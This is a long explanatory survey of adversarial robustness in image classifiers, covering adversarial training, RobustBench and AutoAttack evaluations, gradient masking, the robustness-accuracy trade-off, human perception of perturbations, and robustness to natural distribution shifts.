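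Part of the correlation comes from the sampling method. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the same as the ordinary network's samples. Those samples have so many dimensions because the search barely changed the noise it started from. In a robust network, the search has to move the image much farther from the noise, which replaces more of the noise with patterns that the samples share. A lower participation ratio and a greater distance from the noise are therefore largely signs of the same thing, and both should follow from training that makes a network's answer hard to change. The result doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions would itself make a network robust.

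The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% confidence on real photographs, while robust ones typically give 60% to 70% to photographs they label correctly. For a robust network, the search must therefore find an image that gets a higher confidence score than most real photographs of cats, which may account for some of the drop in dimensions.

### People also accept noisy cats

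Salvatore and colleagues compared the images that a network accepts with existing photographs, but people accept many other images too. If we add a little grain to a picture of a cat, in any of the 3,072 directions, everyone still sees a cat.

This objection is correct in the strict sense. A network's confidence is a continuous function of the image, so if it is above 0.9 for one image, it is also above 0.9 for every image close enough to that one. The set of images above 0.9 therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the robust ones. The same is true for people if their confidence also varies continuously. A strict count of dimensions can't distinguish people from networks, or robust networks from fragile ones.

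The participation ratio is harder to inflate, because it depends on how much the images vary in each direction. Suppose photographs of cats have a standard deviation of 0.25 per value and a participation ratio of 10. Adding plainly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13. Noise of 0.3, which exceeds the variation in the photographs themselves, raises it to about 59. Even if we count all these noisy images as cats, the ratio stays far below 3,060.

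The gap is less certain if we also sample the human set by starting from noise. If we added cats at a third of their normal contrast to images of pure noise, the resulting set would have a participation ratio of about 1,100. If people could still confidently recognise the cats, the human figure would be higher than the roughly 250 of the most robust networks. Nobody has run this experiment, so we don't know how people would compare with networks under the same procedure.

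"Exponential" misalignment is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because even a network that closely matches a person could count as exponentially misaligned by volume. If both sets have 3,072 dimensions and the network's set is 1% wider than the person's in each, its volume is 1.01³⁰⁷² times as large, or about 19 trillion times.

The objection doesn't explain away the samples themselves. An ordinary classifier labels certain images of static as cats with more than 90% confidence, though no person would. It is therefore hard to argue that the region of image space it labels "cat" matches the one people would, whatever dimension we assign to that region. But the same classifier labels 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and photographs make up such a tiny part of image space that its behaviour on static hardly affects that score.

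## Can training remove adversarial examples, and do the ones that remain fool people?

Most of the robust networks in the experiments above came from adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered. It is the most successful defence so far, but the best networks it has produced still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Some of the altered images that fool these networks also fool people.

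### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as two nested problems. Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an image with the correct label y, and δ for a change within the budget. The goal is to find

min over θ of the average over all images of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where L is the loss. The inner problem is the attacker's, who wants the most damaging change to each image. The outer problem is the trainer's, who wants weights that keep the loss low even after that change. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed there.

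Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed a leading recipe for CIFAR-10. One step of it goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of 2,048 labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of the projected gradient attack on every image. Each step moves every value by 2/255, and no value may end up more than 8/255 from its original.
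3. Calculate the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. (Their loss also has a term for the unaltered images, to protect clean accuracy.)
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The third step treats the attack as fixed, although adjusting the weights slightly also shifts the worst change slightly. This hardly matters near a peak of the loss, where moving δ a little barely changes the loss. But the network's weak points shift as training goes on, so the program has to attack every batch afresh. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with an attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

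With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and more than 89% on handwritten digits. They also found that a robust network needs far more capacity than one that only labels unaltered images. A boundary that avoids the whole region around each image is more complicated than one that only separates the images.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Adversarial training and robustness testing are both limited by the attack they use. One attack's failure doesn't rule out another's success, so the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. With a weak attack, that bound can be much too high.

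To make results comparable, RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one raising the loss and the other aiming at particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeping those that help. The network gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks.

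According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported in almost every case. Some of the defenses that failed are still in the CIFAR-10 table, where four of the 98 defended networks have a robust accuracy below 2%, including one at exactly 0%.

AutoAttack can also miss errors. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a filter to an adversarially trained network. When a feature inside the network is close to its average value, the filter replaces it with the average, so small changes to the feature have no effect. This might block an attack, but it might also just hide the gradient. Where the filter makes the network flat, the gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow.

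Under AutoAttack, the filter seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attacker can get around the filter's flat parts by replacing the filter with a smooth function when calculating gradients, then applying the resulting change to the real network. That attack reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy without the filter. For another network on the list, the filter seemed to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%.

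Adapted attacks sometimes find much larger errors. They lowered measured accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20% for a network based on differential equations, and from 18.50% to 7.40% for one that keeps only its strongest activations in each layer. RobustBench explains on its front page that such evaluations are valuable but too slow to standardise, so it restricts which kinds of network may enter and invites outsiders to submit better attacks.

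Tests that use less compute can overstate robustness even more. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 attack steps instead of the default 100, on a quarter of the test images, and acknowledges that some borderline images escape the attack as a result.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network in the RobustBench table, the proven lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound from AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within half a percentage point. But that network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. We have only an upper bound for the networks at the top of the table.

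### A defence whose gradients looked right

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that didn't depend on adversarial training. Their classifier looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, makes predictions from several of its layers, and combines these predictions so that no single one can dominate. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks that pushed an image towards a class also tended to produce something a person could recognise as belonging to that class.

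Later that year Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated the defence with an attack that took its design into account, and most of its apparent robustness disappeared. The random noise and the way of combining predictions had masked the gradients, as the filter in *MeanSparse* did, but with far greater effect. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise and using a simpler combining rule when calculating gradients.

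The searches did produce recognisable images, and this result doesn't change that, but such images don't show that the network is robust. A search that follows the gradient finds one way to change an image so that it gets a wrong label, while robustness depends on all the ways. The classifier could answer "cat" after a large change that looks like a cat and also after a much smaller one that looks like static. The design may even make the search more likely to find the recognisable change, because a gradient averaged over blurred and noisy copies tends to contain broad shapes instead of fine speckle.

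Adversarially trained networks withstand strong attacks and also have recognisable gradients. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that the pixels such a network is most sensitive to line up with what people notice in the picture. Moving an image from one class to another along these gradients gave clean transitions like those of a GAN.

### The best results so far

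The best published results as of late 2026 still appear to be from 2024. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. For ImageNet, its top entry combines the *MeanSparse* filter with the Swin-L design, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). But *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a considerably better network, trained on more than a billion web images.

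| Images and budget per value | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary baseline | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with the *MeanSparse* filter | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with the *MeanSparse* filter | 78.80% | 62.12% |
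| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet attacks are allowed perturbations only half as large and the classifier chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten. Bunzel's ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack might lower it, as one lowered the CIFAR-10 figure.

More classes make the problem harder. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes, Bunzel gives the best robust accuracy as 44.78%, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%.

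### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Every robust CIFAR-10 network in the table labels unaltered photographs less accurately than the ordinary baseline. Tsipras and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and prove that it is unavoidable in a simple artificial task.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the others is a random number from a bell curve with average ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. The first number predicts y fairly reliably, while each of the others on its own does only slightly better than chance.

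Together, the weak clues are more accurate than the strong one. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak clue from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong clue, the first number, because it is always 1 or −1.

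Even a classifier that combines both kinds of clue can't be both accurate and robust. Among 1,000 positive examples and 1,000 negative ones, the first number is +1 in 950 of the positives and, misleadingly, in 50 of the negatives. When the attacker shifts the weak clues of those 950 positives, they look exactly like the 50 misleading negatives, so no classifier can tell them apart.

Suppose the classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered examples, with ten errors among the negatives. Even if all ten are among the 50 misleading ones, it calls only 20% of that group positive. It therefore calls only 20% of the 950 attacked positives positive, which is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

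δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 95%, this is 19δ. A clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of up to 76%, and 95% allows 95%.

Adversarial training reaches that last solution by dropping the weak clues. If a linear classifier gives a weak clue the weight w, the clue adds 0.03w to the average score for the right label, but the attack subtracts 0.06w, so the best weight under attack is zero. The first number adds 0.9w on average and loses only 0.06w, so the classifier keeps it. The weak clues are non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues later defined them.

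More data would not help in this task, because the conflict is in the examples themselves. Photographs may not have this conflict, since people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a good solution exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from such patterns and lose it when trained not to use them.

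The experiments partly support this. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the number of images grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

The loss in accuracy depends on the comparison. The best robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the RobustBench baseline, but it is much larger and also learned from 300 million generated images. It is 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey, which is 99.5% accurate but also differs in design and training. Because of these other differences, neither comparison isolates the effect of training on attacks.

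Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches were only approximate, but those on ImageNet were exact because Bunzel found results for an ordinary network of every design. Only two robust networks beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

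Later work has reduced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but has not eliminated it. One approach mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. RobustBench lists one such mixture, MixedNUTS, with a clean accuracy of 95.19%, above the ordinary baseline, and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

Another approach is to scale up training. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. Their larger runs improved both clean and robust accuracy. The robust accuracies below were measured with a 20-step projected gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

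| Network | Labelled or captioned images added to ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | About 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the best possible classifier. Networks well short of that limit can improve in both clean and robust accuracy. For a fixed network and fixed data, the two still conflict. When Wang and colleagues used three attack steps instead of one in the final stage of training ViT-B, robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5% and clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

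### A predicted ceiling near 90%

If scale helps, enough of it might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, ranging from poor to very good. They then fitted formulas for the loss. For perfect generated images, the formula is

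L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, while the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, had reached 70.69%. A larger training run then produced the network that reached 73.71%.

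Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will eventually level off at about 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the record run. They estimate that 10³⁰ operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

The prediction deserves caution because it extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten. The formula assumes a constant floor, the data come from a single family of networks, and a better training method would change the constants. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off in their largest ImageNet runs, though those runs were also far from 90%. The prediction is best understood as an estimate of what the 2024 training method could achieve at larger scale.

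Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong to find out where the remaining errors might come from. Three members of the team labelled these images and said how confident they were, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

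Many of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident labeller, gave the original label, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made a horse, for instance, look like another animal. The rest showed nothing clear. Accuracy can't reach 100% on a benchmark that keeps the original labels for such images. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

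The match between the two figures of about 90% is less informative than it looks, because the attacks did not cause all of people's errors. The total implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. They did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions, so they still got about 11% of those wrong. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to make out. Such errors account for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of 100%.

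The comparison also favours people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack used the network's gradients and was not designed to fool people. Networks also do much better against attacks that don't use their own gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against attacks that used its gradients, but more than 64% accurate against attacks that had no access to them. The human accuracy of 90% should be compared with the second kind of figure. Nobody knows how accurate people would be against an attack made for their own visual system, but they could only do worse than 90%.

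### Attacks on networks that also work on people

The invalid images raise the question of whether changes that fool a network also affect people. If they do, the network must rely at least partly on patterns that people also respond to.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples fool people who see them only briefly. They made the examples by attacking a group of image classifiers, modified to blur pictures somewhat as the eye does, and changed each pixel value by at most 32 of 255 steps. Participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a random pattern that cut off further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the originals or on control pictures, to which the same changes had been added upside down. Flipping a change keeps its size and texture but breaks its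 fit with the picture, so lower image quality alone can't explain the extra mistakes.

People may be easier to fool when they see an image so briefly. Bartoldson and colleagues note that adversarial examples made using ordinary networks fooled people only under time pressure. In 2023, however, Veerabadran and colleagues found a subtler effect when people had longer to look. They showed people two versions of the same picture, each altered to push a network towards a different class, and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, and people felt they were guessing. Yet they chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

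These two results are easy to overstate, because a change that makes a network confidently call a vase a cat only slightly biases a person towards "cat", and detecting that bias takes many answers. People and ordinary networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but the networks give them far more weight. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that some non-robust features belong to recognisable things.

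Attacks on robust networks affect people far more strongly than attacks on ordinary networks. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs, keeping each change small in Euclidean distance, and asked people what they saw. Random changes of that size and changes designed to fool ordinary networks barely affected people's answers. Changes designed to fool an adversarially trained network often made people report a different object, and the researchers could steer people's answers towards a chosen class. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that extra viewing time doesn't necessarily help with images like these.

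The random changes show that people, like networks, are stable under most changes of this size. But human vision also has particular directions in which a modest change has a large effect. Nobody had found these directions by studying people alone. Researchers found them by using the robust network, which would hardly have been possible if what it uses to recognize a dog had nothing in common with what we use. The result also weakens the claim that people are a clear exception to theorems about fragile classifiers, although the changes that affect people are larger than those that fool an ordinary network.

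For this to work, though, a network only has to share some of the patterns that matter to people. The experiments start from clear photographs and change them towards a class until people notice, so they show where the network and people agree on which changes make an image look more like that class. They provide much less evidence about whether both would put the boundary between two classes in the same place.

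### Do robust networks draw the same boundaries as people?

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the boundaries directly. They took four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagree:

1. Choose two classifiers, f and g, and two classes, A and B, from a set of eight that includes lion, golden retriever and race car.
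2. Start with a random code for BigGAN, an image generator that can also mix classes.
3. Adjust the code to minimise −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x), where x is the generated picture. The result is small only if f is sure of A and g is sure of B.
4. Repeat this eight times from different starts and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

The search tried variations and kept the better ones. It didn't use gradients, so masked gradients couldn't interfere with it. It produced 1,008 pictures across six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, choosing between A and B and saying how sure they were.

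On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, a classifier's answer matched a participant's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched that participant's 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous.

The experiment's design partly guarantees the figures near 50%. Two classifiers label each picture differently, so a person who has to choose between their labels always agrees with exactly one of them. The average for all four classifiers therefore has to be 50%, however good or bad they are. The result is still informative because no classifier scored far above the others. If one had shared people's boundaries, it would have scored in the eighties and the others well below 50%.

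Classifiers that had no part in making the pictures give a better measure of the general gap between networks and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench. On average, these networks agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but clearly worse than the 81.3% agreement between two participants.

Even this probably exaggerates the disagreement on everyday pictures, because the search targeted pictures that robust classifiers get wrong, and networks with similar training are likely to struggle with the same ones. Robust training may still bring networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues with small images, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But when two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't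 recognize anything in the pictures. Reznik and colleagues used a generator to avoid such pictures, and found that robust networks can also be confidently wrong about pictures that most people classify the same way.

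## Does adversarial fragility predict how a network fails in ordinary use?

Most of the images a network sees are not adversarial. A self-driving car encounters rain, a dirty lens and unfamiliar lorries far more often than an attack. If the networks that resist attacks also cope best with these ordinary problems, robust accuracy would be a good general measure of reliability. Researchers can check this by testing the same networks on both and seeing whether the scores are correlated.

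There is reason to expect adversarial fragility to predict errors under random noise, because Ford and colleagues' formula relates the error rate in noise to the distance to the nearest error. The formula doesn't cover fog, which is not random noise, or a photograph of a chair from an odd angle, which is not a small change to any other photograph. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature can be extremely sensitive to adversarial changes without being brittle under other shifts. An attacker can easily reverse a faint pattern of pixels, but an accidental change is unlikely to match the pattern closely enough to reverse it.

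### Damaged photographs and new photographs

The standard test of robustness to ordinary image damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It corrupts ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

Other tests use pictures that nobody has edited but that differ from the training set. Recent papers such as *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still use most of these:

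- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.
- ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

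Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks on tests of both kinds. More accurate networks usually do better on shifted photographs too, so they first worked out what score to expect from a network's ordinary accuracy. Let acc₁ be a network's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that networks with no special robustness training typically reach at that level. The effective robustness of a network f is

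ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

If ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy usually score 68% on the new photographs, a network with the same standard accuracy that scores 70% on them has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted the shifted accuracy of ordinary networks almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues asked whether networks with high effective robustness to corruptions or attacks also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Squaring these correlations shows that one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other for corruptions, and less than 1% for attacks.

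However, there was little variation to predict, so a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. The most robust of the highly accurate networks did only about 2 points better than expected on ImageNetV2, and the random error of a score on its 10,000 photographs is about half a point. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts they compared, but adversarial training did make a difference on two kinds of test.

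One of these used sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and scored each network on the frame it handled worst in each set. Networks were also tested on ImageNet-R. The table compares the scores of adversarially trained networks with the expected score, and with the scores of the same kind of network without adversarial training.

| Test | Networks | Compared with the expected score | Compared with ordinary training |
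|---|---|---|---|
| Worst frame, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Average | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Worst frame, YTBB-Robust | Average | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | Most robust one | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

The first two rows look contradictory because adversarial training lowers accuracy on the main frame. Suppose an ordinary network gets 70% of the main frames right and 55% of the worst ones, while an adversarially trained network gets 50% and 45%. The adversarially trained network loses 5 points instead of 15, and its 45% might beat the 38% we would expect from its accuracy on the main frames. But the ordinary network is still the better choice for anyone who wants correct labels.

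It makes sense that attack resistance helps most with video, because choosing the worst of several nearly identical frames is a mild form of attack, with the camera supplying the small changes. ImageNet-R is different, since a painting of a dog isn't close to any photograph of one. Many of its pictures lack the fine texture of real fur or metal, and adversarial training makes a network rely less on such detail.

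Earlier work found that adversarial training can make networks less robust to other shifts, specifically those that break a misleading correlation in the training data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on this finding and identifies exceptions when the attack budget is small.

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) tested classifiers by changing a picture's latent code instead of its pixels, on three classification tasks with five classifiers each. Classifiers with higher clean accuracy withstood these changes better, but classifiers that resisted pixel attacks did not. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that errors on the data manifold are mostly ordinary errors.

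### Why attack training helps with blur and hurts with fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the mixed results on corruptions by the scale of the patterns that each corruption changes. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad, like the gradual change from a bright sky to dark ground, and high-frequency waves are fine, like fur or grain. If C(X) is the corrupted version of a picture X, the high-frequency share of the corruption is

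‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where H is a filter that keeps only the finer waves. For CIFAR-10, their filter keeps a square of 27 by 27 frequencies out of 32 by 32. Random noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so its share is about 71%. A uniform change in brightness has a share of zero.

Networks can classify images using either coarse or fine patterns. When Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet so heavily that only blobs of colour remained, a network trained on the filtered images still labelled over 30% of test pictures correctly. Another network, trained on images that kept only fine patterns nearly invisible to people, reached 50%.

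Most of the signal in a natural photograph is in its broad patterns. The fine detail is faint enough for a small adversarial perturbation to overwhelm, so adversarial training teaches the network to rely on broad patterns instead. Training on random noise has much the same effect. Noise and blur mainly change fine detail, so networks trained in either way should handle them well. Fog and reduced contrast, however, change the broad patterns that these networks rely on more heavily.

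The results on CIFAR-10-C mostly fit this account. Each figure for a corruption is an average over the five levels of severity.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on attacks | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
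| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how we average. The adversarially trained network's average accuracy on corrupted pictures is nearly 4 points higher than the ordinary network's. But it is 8% worse by mean corruption error, the usual summary for these benchmarks, which divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the baseline's (here the ordinary network's) and averages the ratios. The ratio is 0.46 for glass blur but 2.6 for brighter pictures, where the ordinary network makes so few errors that the ratio is high even though the error rate only rises from 5% to 13%. The adversarially trained network is the better choice for blurred pictures, but not for foggy ones.

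AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of edited pictures, did better than both on average without any training on attacks. It improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast edits from the mixture.

The frequency account doesn't explain every result. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequency were all that mattered, its accuracy should have risen. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns more easily than broad ones because photographs contain so much of their information in the broad ones.

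Sensitivity to fine detail doesn't fully explain adversarial examples either. Attacks on the ordinary network used finer patterns than natural pictures contain, so several researchers had tried to block them by compressing pictures, which removes fine detail. But the ordinary network was sensitive to changes at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine patterns can use broader ones. Even without a search for an effective attack, adding one strong, regular wave pattern to ImageNet pictures could push accuracy below 10%, although people could still see what the pictures showed.

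### CLIP is robust to new photographs but not to attacks

A network can be very robust in ordinary use and still have almost no resistance to attack, so the two are different properties. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, is an example. When OpenAI introduced it in 2021, it compared one version with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. CLIP correctly labelled 60.2% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, while the ResNet labelled 25.2% correctly. But in 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy to about zero by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

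A likely reason for the difference is that CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, which include drawings, paintings and objects seen from odd angles. Sketches differ from ImageNet's photographs but are common on the web, while pictures altered to fool CLIP are rare there. Taori and colleagues similarly found that training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts. Quantity alone wasn't enough, since one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse on ImageNetV2 than its accuracy predicted.

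Further training can use up this advantage. *TRACER* (2026) compares a smaller CLIP model before and after several kinds of fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuned with FLYP | 82.7% | 71.3% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuned with TRACER | 82.8% | 79.3% | 54.9% | 64.1% |

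FLYP, an earlier fine-tuning method, raised ImageNet accuracy by 14 points but average accuracy on distribution-shifted images by only one. Accuracy on paintings and toys fell. TRACER's method, which penalises the network during fine-tuning to preserve what it had learned, kept more of the benefit.

The scores in the ImageNet-A column depend on which network was used to choose the pictures. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than that network, a ResNet-50, scored close to chance, while every extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy above its level brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Newer networks improve quickly because the pictures weren't chosen to fool them. An attacker who can compute gradients, however, can make new adversarial examples for each new network.

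### From texture towards shape

Networks' reliance on fine texture would explain some failures in both adversarial tests and ordinary use. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and recorded which of the two people and networks named. People named the shape about 96% of the time, while most networks did so only 20% to 30% of the time. This helps explain why blur, snow and drawings confused the networks.

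The preference for texture over shape has weakened in very large networks. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87% of the time. Size may not be the only cause, because ViT-22B also trained on billions of images. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader argues that excessive reliance on fine patterns goes away at scale and may be specific to convolutional networks. Another asks whether scale is responsible or whether people deliberately trained this reliance out of the larger networks. But fine-tuning can reduce a useful preference for shape, according to a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

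A network that classifies by shape has a concept of "cat" closer to ours in one respect, and should work better when texture is missing. But it isn't necessarily harder to attack. Pictures in which shape and texture conflict show which of the two has more influence on the network, while an attack can combine thousands of weak influences that this test doesn't measure.

### Newer models that read pictures and text

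Chatbots that accept pictures are trained on a much wider range of data than the networks of 2020 were. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) ran several of them on the ImageNet tests by prompting them to choose from a list of classes, and compared them with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the same tests.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch |
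|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.37% | 78.33% | 66.96% | 73.24% |
| GPT-4o | 77.20% | 71.57% | 62.46% | 67.30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.78% | 75.79% | 55.67% | 69.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.85% | 54.45% | 40.76% | 57.42% |

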